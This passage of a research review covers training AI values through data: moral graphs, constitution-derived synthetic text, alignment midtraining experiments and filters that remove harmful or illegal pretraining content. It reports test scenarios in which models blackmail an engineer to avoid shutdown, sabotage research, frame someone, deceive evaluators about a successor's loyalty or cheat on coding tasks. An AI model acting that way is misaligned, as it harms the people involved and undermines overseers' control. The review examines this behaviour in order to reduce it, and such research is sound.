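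These datasets contain a language model's idea of wisdom, not that of the 500 Americans. The institute collected or generated harmful, heavy and exploratory questions, had a language model work out which considerations would be worth attending to in each situation, and then generated answers to match. No participants voted on these considerations. The trained model marks which consideration inspired which part of its reply, so its answers are easier to inspect. For example, it can tag a sentence recommending extreme sports with the feeling of being fully alive.

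There is little evidence on performance. The institute had 78 online workers evaluate answers to questions the model had not seen. The workers found the model's answers more interesting and novel, but the institute did not regard the results as conclusive. The evaluation did not test whether training on a moral graph makes a model behave better. Edelman and colleagues describe the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

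The institute still thinks developers need something like a moral graph. In *Model Integrity and Character* (2026), it praises the detail of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, but objects that the constitution has no formal account of how values relate to each other or how to revise them.

### Imitating people held to be wise

Another option is to skip the voting and train a model on material from people who already have a reputation for wisdom. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong sketches a process in which a developer could train a model on general text, then on serious writing such as philosophy essays, and then on everything available from a group of people chosen as wise. The developer would then make a separate version for each person, and users could consult several versions or have them debate.

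Leong prefers training models to imitate philosophers over training a single model on ratings of how wise its answers are, partly because imitation is easier to check. Finding out whether advice was wise can take years, but a living philosopher can immediately tell the developer, "I would never say that." If the philosopher is dead, the developer can leave some of their writings out of the training data and test whether the model predicts them.

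Imitation also keeps each person's outlook intact. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but someone who mixes their principles could end up with a foolish plan. The moral graph could have the same problem, because its winning cards come from people with different outlooks. Its context labels help only if the principles that conflict apply in different contexts.

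One difficulty is deciding who should choose the wise people. Leong replies that any method involves choosing whose judgement to trust. A company that trains on ratings also makes this choice, and a list of names at least makes it visible. Different projects could choose different people, and the first people chosen could help identify who is missing.

The point about visibility seems right, and visibility is an advantage over using anonymous annotators. The last suggestion is less convincing, because people tend to recognise wisdom in those who resemble them. Zen Buddhism has long handled this problem by having a recognised teacher decide when a student is ready to teach. This works for people who accept the teacher's authority, but an AI company with users of every faith and none has no such authority to appeal to. Leong also describes the comparison as a set of quick judgements, and no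 experiment supports it.

### The 2026 consultations with religious traditions

In 2026 several AI companies consulted members of religious traditions. Anthropic's meetings are the best documented. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting in late March with about 15 religious thinkers. Participants understood it as an effort to refine Claude's constitution. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, found everyone in his session eager to listen but unsure what to do with the information.

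Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* gives a total of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it aims to learn how good character forms without adopting any one tradition's worldview. It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor".

Critics doubt that traditions can contribute in this way. The Associated Press report *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who objects to treating religion as a rule book from which a company can extract principles. This approach suits faiths built around scripture, chiefly the Abrahamic ones, but distorts those whose followers do not see them primarily as systems of ethics. It also leaves out the ritual and relationships in every faith.

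Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that when AI combines traditions, it "throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it. A living tradition can absorb ideas from outside, but gradually and on its own terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, which is close to what Carozza fears.

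Anthropic's aim partly avoids Keane's objection, because the question of how character forms is about practice and upbringing as much as rules. After scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic experimented with giving Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. The company reports markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests, but it gives no figures and doesn't yet know how much of the effect comes from simply pausing. The tool may well be useful, but it reduces a relationship with another person to a short message, which is the kind of loss that Keane describes.

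These meetings have also not produced a public dataset of labelled judgements or texts that anyone could use to train or test a model. Anthropic says only that the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains and the behaviours it tests. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Salt Lake Tribune, says that participants signed nondisclosure agreements and that key parts of many conversations had to stay confidential.

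Green believes Anthropic is sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging AI companies by their actions and incentives, whatever their intentions. That is difficult here because there is no public record showing whether anything scholars said at Anthropic's meetings reached Claude. Klingefjord and colleagues, by contrast, can trace a winning card back to the people who contributed to it.

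## What changes in a model trained on texts about good conduct?

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used an early values dataset of only 80 texts to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive topics. They first wrote a position on each of eight topics. On human characteristics, for example, the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of it. They then wrote 70 questions on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten on topics where GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, following outlines for the ten difficult ones. The researchers checked the other 70 answers and edited them where they strayed from the positions.

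They trained versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these texts. Three annotators scored how well each answer matched the position, without knowing which model had written it. The trained models scored significantly higher than the originals, and the improvement grew with model size. To test whether any well-written text would have the same effect, the researchers also trained models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. On an automated measure of toxicity, these models scored between the originals and the models trained on the conduct texts, so good prose explained only part of the effect. The largest model trained on the conduct texts stayed within about 1% of the original's accuracy on most capability tests.

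The test questions covered the same eight topics as the training texts and used the same format, and the annotators graded answers against the positions those texts expressed. The experiment therefore showed that a model can learn the positions in a set of texts from very few examples, but it did not show that the model's conduct had improved in general. The researchers also had the models complete phrases about social groups. The original model's most typical words for women included a slur and a body part, while the trained models produced "independent" but also "tomboy". For Jewish people, the trained models replaced derogatory words with "intelligence", a milder stereotype.

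Solaiman and Dennison say that their positions come from a US cultural perspective. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the process takes a lot of labour, time and money, and that its results depend on the values of the people who write and evaluate the texts.

### Who writes the training text now

Developers have since cut the labour by having models write most of the text. People write a governing document, and a model turns it into conversations, stories and articles. The best-documented example is the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published in January as *Claude's Constitution*. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write texts that explain it, conversations where it is relevant and answers that follow it, and to rank possible answers.

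The constitution mostly explains reasons and contains few strict rules. Askell and colleagues worry that training on a narrow rule can change a model's broader understanding of itself. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

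People still decide what the document says, which failures to work on and which tests to use. They also write the instructions for the models that produce the text. In the examples printed in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), they forbid common names such as Chen and Smith, ask for some documents that criticise the constitution, and complain that the simulated users are too polite and well organised to sound human. Claude then derives principles from the constitution, invents scenarios, and drafts, reviews and rewrites the texts. The paper lists no step in which a person reads each text, whereas in PALMS people wrote or checked every answer.

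The result still depends on the writers' values, but those values now come from a company document as interpreted by an existing model. If that model misreads the document, the error could recur in thousands of texts. Models also contributed to the document, which lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic asks current models for feedback on it.

### Refusing a temptation and explaining why

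Kutasov and colleagues wanted to fix a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models in 2025. In one test, the model reads company emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the decision. One similar test gives it a chance to sabotage research, and another to frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

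As a first remedy, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then regenerated the answers with an added instruction to think carefully about matters such as honesty, established rules and human decision-making, and deleted the instruction before training. In the new answers, the model resisted the same kinds of temptation but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on these answers worked far better.

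| Training text | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, temptation refused | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because its conversations look nothing like the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid complains that attackers exploit the time it takes to get human approval for defensive measures, and asks whether automated systems should be free to act on a larger share of the network. Claude declines to name a threshold because the people responsible for the grid should decide that. It asks why an automated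 response once cut off 47,000 customers and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude faces no threat of shutdown in this conversation and has no chance to blackmail anyone.

The advice set matched the larger set of test-like scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the text. (The report's introduction gives the final rate as zero, but the figures for individual steps imply about 1%.) The advice set also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The broader result matters because training on copies of a test can make the test useless. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

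Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. Their evidence suggests this, but the comparison doesn't isolate reasons. The added instruction also told the model to be honest, defer to people and respect norms, so it may have changed the answers in other ways. The report includes one answer written without the instruction, and even that answer gives a reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system. A cleaner experiment would remove the reasoning from the good answers.

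The quality of the answers also seems to have mattered, at least as much as the fact that they gave ethical advice. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant passage in view. Without the rewrite, the rate of misaligned actions rose back to 19%, nearly as high as with no training.

### Teaching a model what to expect of AI

A developer can also shape a model's expectations before training it to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. It may treat the emails about Kyle as the opening of a drama and continue as a science fiction AI would. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

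Tice and colleagues tested the underlying idea most directly, because the corpora for their 6.9-billion-parameter models differed only in text about AI. Besides the ordinary model and the one given extra documents about well-behaved AI, they trained one with the same number of extra documents about badly behaved AI and one on a corpus with text about AI filtered out. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option before post-training. The team had generated documents about scenarios similar to those in the first set of questions, but not to those in the second.

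| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filter was a blocklist that flagged general discussion of AI and negative mentions of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000. The team replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with other text from the same corpus. The drop from 45% to 31% is good evidence that text about AI influences how a model expects an AI to act. It doesn't show that the bad portrayals are responsible, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion.

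Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on filtered data had seen very little text about how an AI might act when the stakes are high. Their favourable documents often show an AI considering the bad option, then rejecting it and explaining why. That fits the results with Claude, which learned more from refusals with explanations than from refusals alone.

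### What the two-option questions can show

These percentages come from 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its own successor can either make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The team asked every question in eight versions, with the answers in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't affect the score.

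A model that guesses on every question would score 50%. The scores for ordinary web text (45%) and for the model given bad examples (51%) are both close to that. Small models may score near 50% because they can hardly tell the options apart, or because they have no settled tendency, so the 45% doesn't show that a model tends to choose harm nearly half the time. The 9% is much more informative, since a model can't reach it by guessing.

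The model could still produce this result by learning to recognise the answer that a good AI gives. The team generated about 2,800 favourable documents for every question in the first set, so those questions were close to the training text. The effect was just as strong on the 1,503 held-out questions, which are a better test, but the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on related subjects. The model being tested also only picks an option and takes no action. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for long tasks with tools, and that they had the resources for only one training run for each corpus.

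Kutasov and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained a model on documents about the constitution, written as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, and on stories about AI characters with good judgement. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed a character staying calm or setting limits in a difficult conversation. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, so the training generalised from text to action, though it did not eliminate blackmail.

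They also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The chats taught the content of the constitution less well than the documents did. The researchers guess that models are used to absorbing facts from documents, but that a chat could instead teach a model that its character likes to make things up about itself. They say they don't fully understand the difference.

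### Does the effect survive later training?

After training a model on these documents, a developer will train it much further. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, including some about safety. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with favourable documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training still gave most of the benefit. On general capability tests, the models trained with favourable documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average.

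Oddly, after post-training, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train to avoid it. A similar idea motivates rewriting harmful pages with added context instead of deleting them.

OpenAI researchers found the same pattern in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), using the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of favourable documents, another on the same amount of unfavourable ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

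On the two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On most of the chat tests, which covered topics such as deception and harmful advice, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. When the models had to act as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. If so, much of the benefit on the chat tests had little to do with good examples.

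Anthropic's results look more durable than OpenAI's. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to versions of a small Claude model trained with and without constitution documents. The versions trained with the documents started ahead on the alignment tests and stayed ahead. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to ethics. The two companies also used different documents and models, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

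In a smaller study, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) followed the fading more closely. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more compassionate towards animals, a value that ordinary safety training mostly does not address. They trained one copy on a few thousand documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers, then gave both unrelated training on following instructions. An AI judge scored both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

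| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents initially led by 36 points, but the lead vanished after training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. The initial lead also overstates the advantage of documents, because that copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other from 0.19 million. The other copy's score rose with the unrelated training, so the test probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The judge's scores have not been compared with those of human experts.

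More encouragingly, training on documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people than training on documents about urban density did, and this effect lasted through further training. But the documents were an odd way to teach a virtue, because their template included the claim that AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-humans, and a program picked the institution that had "confirmed" this from a list. These findings were presumably invented. Anthropic, by contrast, instructs Claude not to fabricate facts about the constitution or the world.

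### When later examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues studied what happens when later training contradicts the documents in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. One group of documents describes clerks who follow a charter under which each run goes to a qualified crew that has had little work that year. Another group describes clerks who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one group or the other.

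Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew, so the examples didn't show which rule to follow. In tests where the two rules led to different choices, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how each copy interpreted the examples.

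The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite rule. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These results are less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples didn't show which rule came first, so the 164 were the only direct instruction the model received on that question.

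That can't be the whole explanation, because a few bad examples do damage even among many good ones. Baines and colleagues repeated part of the work on Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. A model first trains on documents about the values its developer intends, then on answers that follow those values. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the method reduced misbehavior on tests like the blackmail one. The published version trained only on answers misbehaved 48% of the time, compared with 3% for the version also trained on the documents.

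When Baines and colleagues trained their own versions and reversed 2% of the answers, the rate rose from 6% to 31% with the documents. It was 65% without them, so the documents still gave considerable protection. With 20% reversed, the rate for the model trained on the documents returned to 67%, the same as for the untreated model. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, resisted for longer, but the documents had helped it much less to begin with.

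They also examined a simpler claim behind the method, which is that documents change how a model generalises from later examples. In this experiment, documents link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The model then trains on answers that favour cream cheese, and the researchers measure whether it now values affordability or America more in general. If T is the strength of that broader value, the claim requires this quantity to be above zero:

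[T(documents and answers) − T(answers only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket measures the effect of adding the documents when training on answers follows. The second measures the effect of the documents alone, which matters because a model trained on a lot of praise for America may become more pro-American even without training on the answers about cream cheese. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The effect seems to exist, but a developer could not count on it with a new model.

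### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Documents are useful mainly because they might cover situations for which a developer has no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by describing seven charter clauses in the documents but demonstrating only five of them in the later examples. The copy of GLM-4.5-Air trained on the charter documents followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one trained without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the apparent generalisation from principles was probably imitation of worked cases.

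In a second experiment, later training weakened what a model had learned earlier. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", an imaginary programming language with eight unusual rules, and then trained models on programs that used only four of them. The largest model's use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%, even though the examples contained no instruction to drop them. A model trained on a thousand programs without these rules may learn that they are unnecessary.

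Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's effect. Reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in a Gemma model that learned the job from examples, but by only 8 points when the model learned by reinforcement and answered without reasoning first. Another version, which reasoned before answering, sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word and still hired the cheapest crew.

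These are toy problems, mostly with one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the published ones used here. Still, their results help reconcile the other findings. Added text seems to have most influence when later training leaves the model's motive open or rewards the same conduct, as in Anthropic's experiments. Its effect fades when later training is about something else, and a small number of contrary examples can outweigh it. Tice and colleagues' models are a partial exception, since their advantage survived post-training aimed mostly at other harms, but only on two-option questions.

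A developer who relies on such documents therefore has to check the later training data for examples that reward the opposite, and test how the model behaves. Asking the model about its values would not be enough. After training on the 164 contrary examples, the charter copy of GLM-4.5-Air had about the same knowledge of the charter as before, and its answers were about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

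## How does a filter find harmful text in a web-sized corpus?

Developers know what is in the documents about good conduct that they add to training data, but to remove harmful text they first have to find it among billions of pages that nobody has read. The most accurate methods for judging a page take too much compute to run on every page, so most filters give up some accuracy to use less compute.

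### From word lists to large models

Checking pages against a list takes almost no computing, less than any other method. A list of web addresses removes whole sites, and a word list flags pages that contain certain words. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues listed names associated with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. But a list that includes the name of a nerve agent will flag the treaty that bans the agent, and will miss a recipe that uses another name for it.

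Developers train a word-count classifier such as fastText on documents labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns how strongly each word, or pair of neighbouring words, points to either label. It can learn, for example, that "lethal dose" is a stronger sign of harm than "dose". It ignores word order beyond such pairs, so it is poor at distinguishing a page that quotes a threat from a page that makes one.

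A small language model filters better because it processes whole passages. Developers fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled documents. Mendu and colleagues built a 149-million-parameter model called HarmFormer, which processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and classifies the text separately for each of five kinds of harm.

Developers can give a large model a written definition of harm and instruct the model to apply it, without training the model on labelled examples. They can change the filter by editing that text. Apart from the cost, the drawback is that instructions tuned for one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues tuned theirs for GPT-4o, which found 79% of the pages that promote harm in their test set. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%.

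Another method compares two models and needs no written definition. It relies on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary model and made a "canary" version that specialised in weapons text, either by training it on harmful documents or by putting some in its prompt. A document's score is then roughly:

score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary model

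Both models predict a gardening column about equally well, so its score is near zero. A weapons protocol is easier for the canary model to predict, so its score is high. This method probably takes the most compute of the five, because the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for it and every document has to go through two models.

### Why small models do most of the reading

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads and roughly six for each token it trains on. Filtering can still take more computing than training, because a filter also has to read the text it rejects. For its open-weight model Beam, the company Reflection started with 111 trillion tokens of English web text and pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens in all. Reading the whole starting pool with a model of Beam's size would have taken about one and a half times as much computing as the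 pretraining.

Developers have a strong model label a sample of pages, then train a small model to copy its judgements. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two public corpora built from it, FineWeb and C4. They trained their small model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of these pages, leaving out most of the safe ones so that harmful pages would not be too rare to learn from.

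The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same procedure for quality instead of harm. A strong model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the team trained a small classifier on the labels. That classifier scored 0.91 on a set of pages chosen to be tricky, using a measure where 0.5 is chance. A fastText classifier, which takes the least compute, scored only 0.75 after training on the same labels.

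A copy also inherits the mistakes of the model it learned from. HarmFormer's main score is an F1 of 0.85, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. But GPT-4o supplied the labels for that test, so any mistake the two models share counts as a correct answer. On 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published with its own labels, GPT-4o with the researchers' instructions scored 0.80 and HarmFormer scored 0.73. This gap is a fairer estimate of how much performance is lost in copying, although these texts are sentences and HarmFormer was built for web pages.

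### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 19,980 |
| Kept | 50 | 979,020 |

Only 4.5% of the 20,930 documents the classifier removes from the corpus are harmful. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless documents, the same classifier would flag 475 harmful documents and 10 harmless ones, a precision of 98%. Its precision is lower on the corpus because harmful documents are much rarer there, even though its error rates are no higher.

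False alarms usually fall on harmless pages about related subjects, since the pages that most resemble weapons chemistry are about ordinary chemistry. Losing 2% of a corpus this way may matter more than losing 2% at random. A developer could raise the threshold until the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, or 999 of them. If recall fell to 70% as a result, 300 harmful documents would get through instead of 50.

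A remedy that takes less compute is to have a large model check only the flagged documents, about 2% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter for *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford limited the damage from false alarms by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. A second check can restore harmless pages, but it can't catch the 50 harmful ones that the first classifier missed.

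### Discussing a harm and promoting it

Mendu and colleagues label each page for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with the harm, "topical" if it discusses it, and "toxic" if it promotes it or helps someone do it. For example, IBM's introduction to ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. A soundproofing website's page on how to vomit quickly and quietly is also toxic, presumably because it could help someone hide an eating disorder.

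News reports are the hardest pages to classify, because an article about a hateful speech may quote it. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported an incident, and GPT-4o had trouble with them too. HarmFormer's precision on toxic pages was 0.92 for sexual content but only 0.59 for hate and violence, and it missed more than half of the toxic pages in the hate and violence category.

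The researchers used GPT-4o's labels on the three million pages to estimate how common each type is:

| Corpus | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: self-inflicted | All toxic | All topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

The earlier filtering of C4 and FineWeb evidently removed a lot of sexual content. Yet FineWeb had nearly as large a share of toxic pages as the raw crawl, and a larger share that encouraged self-harm. Part of the reason is that quality filters discard shopping pages, which are mostly harmless, and keep pages on subjects such as news, health and law. (The C4 word list also removed writing it should have kept.)

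These percentages are rough because GPT-4o's precision of 0.87 comes from a test set in which up to a third of the pages were toxic. Far fewer pages in an ordinary crawl are toxic, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged pages, although most ordinary pages are easier to judge.

The scheme filters pages by their intent, which suits a developer worried about a model's propensities but is much less suited to keeping out dangerous knowledge. A virology protocol, for example, would probably pass because it doesn't promote anything.

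### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen and colleagues built their filter to find knowledge relevant to weapons. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. For the harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. For the harmful ones, they had a version of the model without safety training answer questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

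On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A fine-tuned classifier based on a much smaller model scored 0.94. Of the two, the researchers could afford to run only the classifier on the whole corpus, so they tried it in three ways: alone, with Sonnet as a second step, and alongside the list of weapons-related names.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. To keep the number of training examples equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Adding the list of names did not consistently help. When they added Sonnet, the filter failed, and models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

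This failure was surprising because the classifier had come first in the test. The researchers suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones. All were exam answers written by closely related models, whereas the corpus contains forum posts, patents and half-finished lecture notes. They also suggest that this kind of harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to convey through labelled examples. Whichever explanation is right, the classifier's high score on synthetic documents was a poor guide to its performance as a filter, and the researchers found this out only by training models on the filtered text, which is expensive.

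The researchers chose the small classifier alone. At one threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get 25%, and the researchers measured the fall relative to that:

knowledge above guessing, unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

knowledge above guessing, filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

relative drop: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

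Subtracting lucky guesses is reasonable, since no filter can remove them, but it also makes a 2.9-point change sound large. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the drop could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and reported this one in detail, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

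The filtered model did not do significantly worse on general knowledge, science, prose or code, and the flagged documents that researchers checked by hand did contain what they wanted to remove. So the filter seems to have targeted the right documents. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment does not show how much a filter would take away from a model that knows the subject well.

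### Fingerprints for illegal images

Developers use hash matching to find images of child sexual abuse, because they can't lawfully collect and label examples in the usual way. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a developer can compare hashes without anyone opening a picture. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

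The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a public index of 5.8 billion links to images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers had assumed that image generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and innocent photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory tested whether the training data also contained abuse images. He used both types of hash, classifiers, and searches for images similar to those already found. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. LAION, the German non-profit behind the index, withdrew it.

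LAION had filtered for such material before the original release, but some got through. For the new version, LAION (2024) compared its index with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. Many of the others were probably already dead, because the same organisations work to get known images taken offline.

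Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported, so LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most adult content. These larger removals also hide the 2,236 links to illegal images among millions of harmless ones. If LAION had removed only those 2,236, anyone could have found them by comparing the old index with the new one.

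The problem affects more than one dataset. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for training, and removed them before training. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that all of Amazon's reports were matches with known images of real victims, not AI-generated ones. Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from, which makes it harder to find the perpetrators.

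### What developers disclose, and what the rules ask

Developers reveal much less about their filters for harmful text than about their filters for good text. The Beam report, from November 2026, has several pages on finding good text, with test scores for its classifiers, but only one paragraph on safety filtering, without figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which says the data went through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". Elsewhere, the card partly attributes the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't explain what changed. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification". In its September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic lists its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, which include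 classifiers that monitor conversations and a bug bounty, but not pretraining filters. Anthropic may still use such filters, but the cards don't show whether the 2025 experiment led to anything.

European law now requires slightly more. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers of general-purpose models must publish, including how they detect and remove illegal content. The EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since August 2026, though Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that measures "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, without confirming that the company used any of them.

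Other developers have disclosed even less. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an audit by the Irish research group AIAL, found that xAI's summary for Grok listed no relevant measures in its section on illegal content. The requirement also covers only illegal content, so it doesn't apply to legal text such as a published virology paper.

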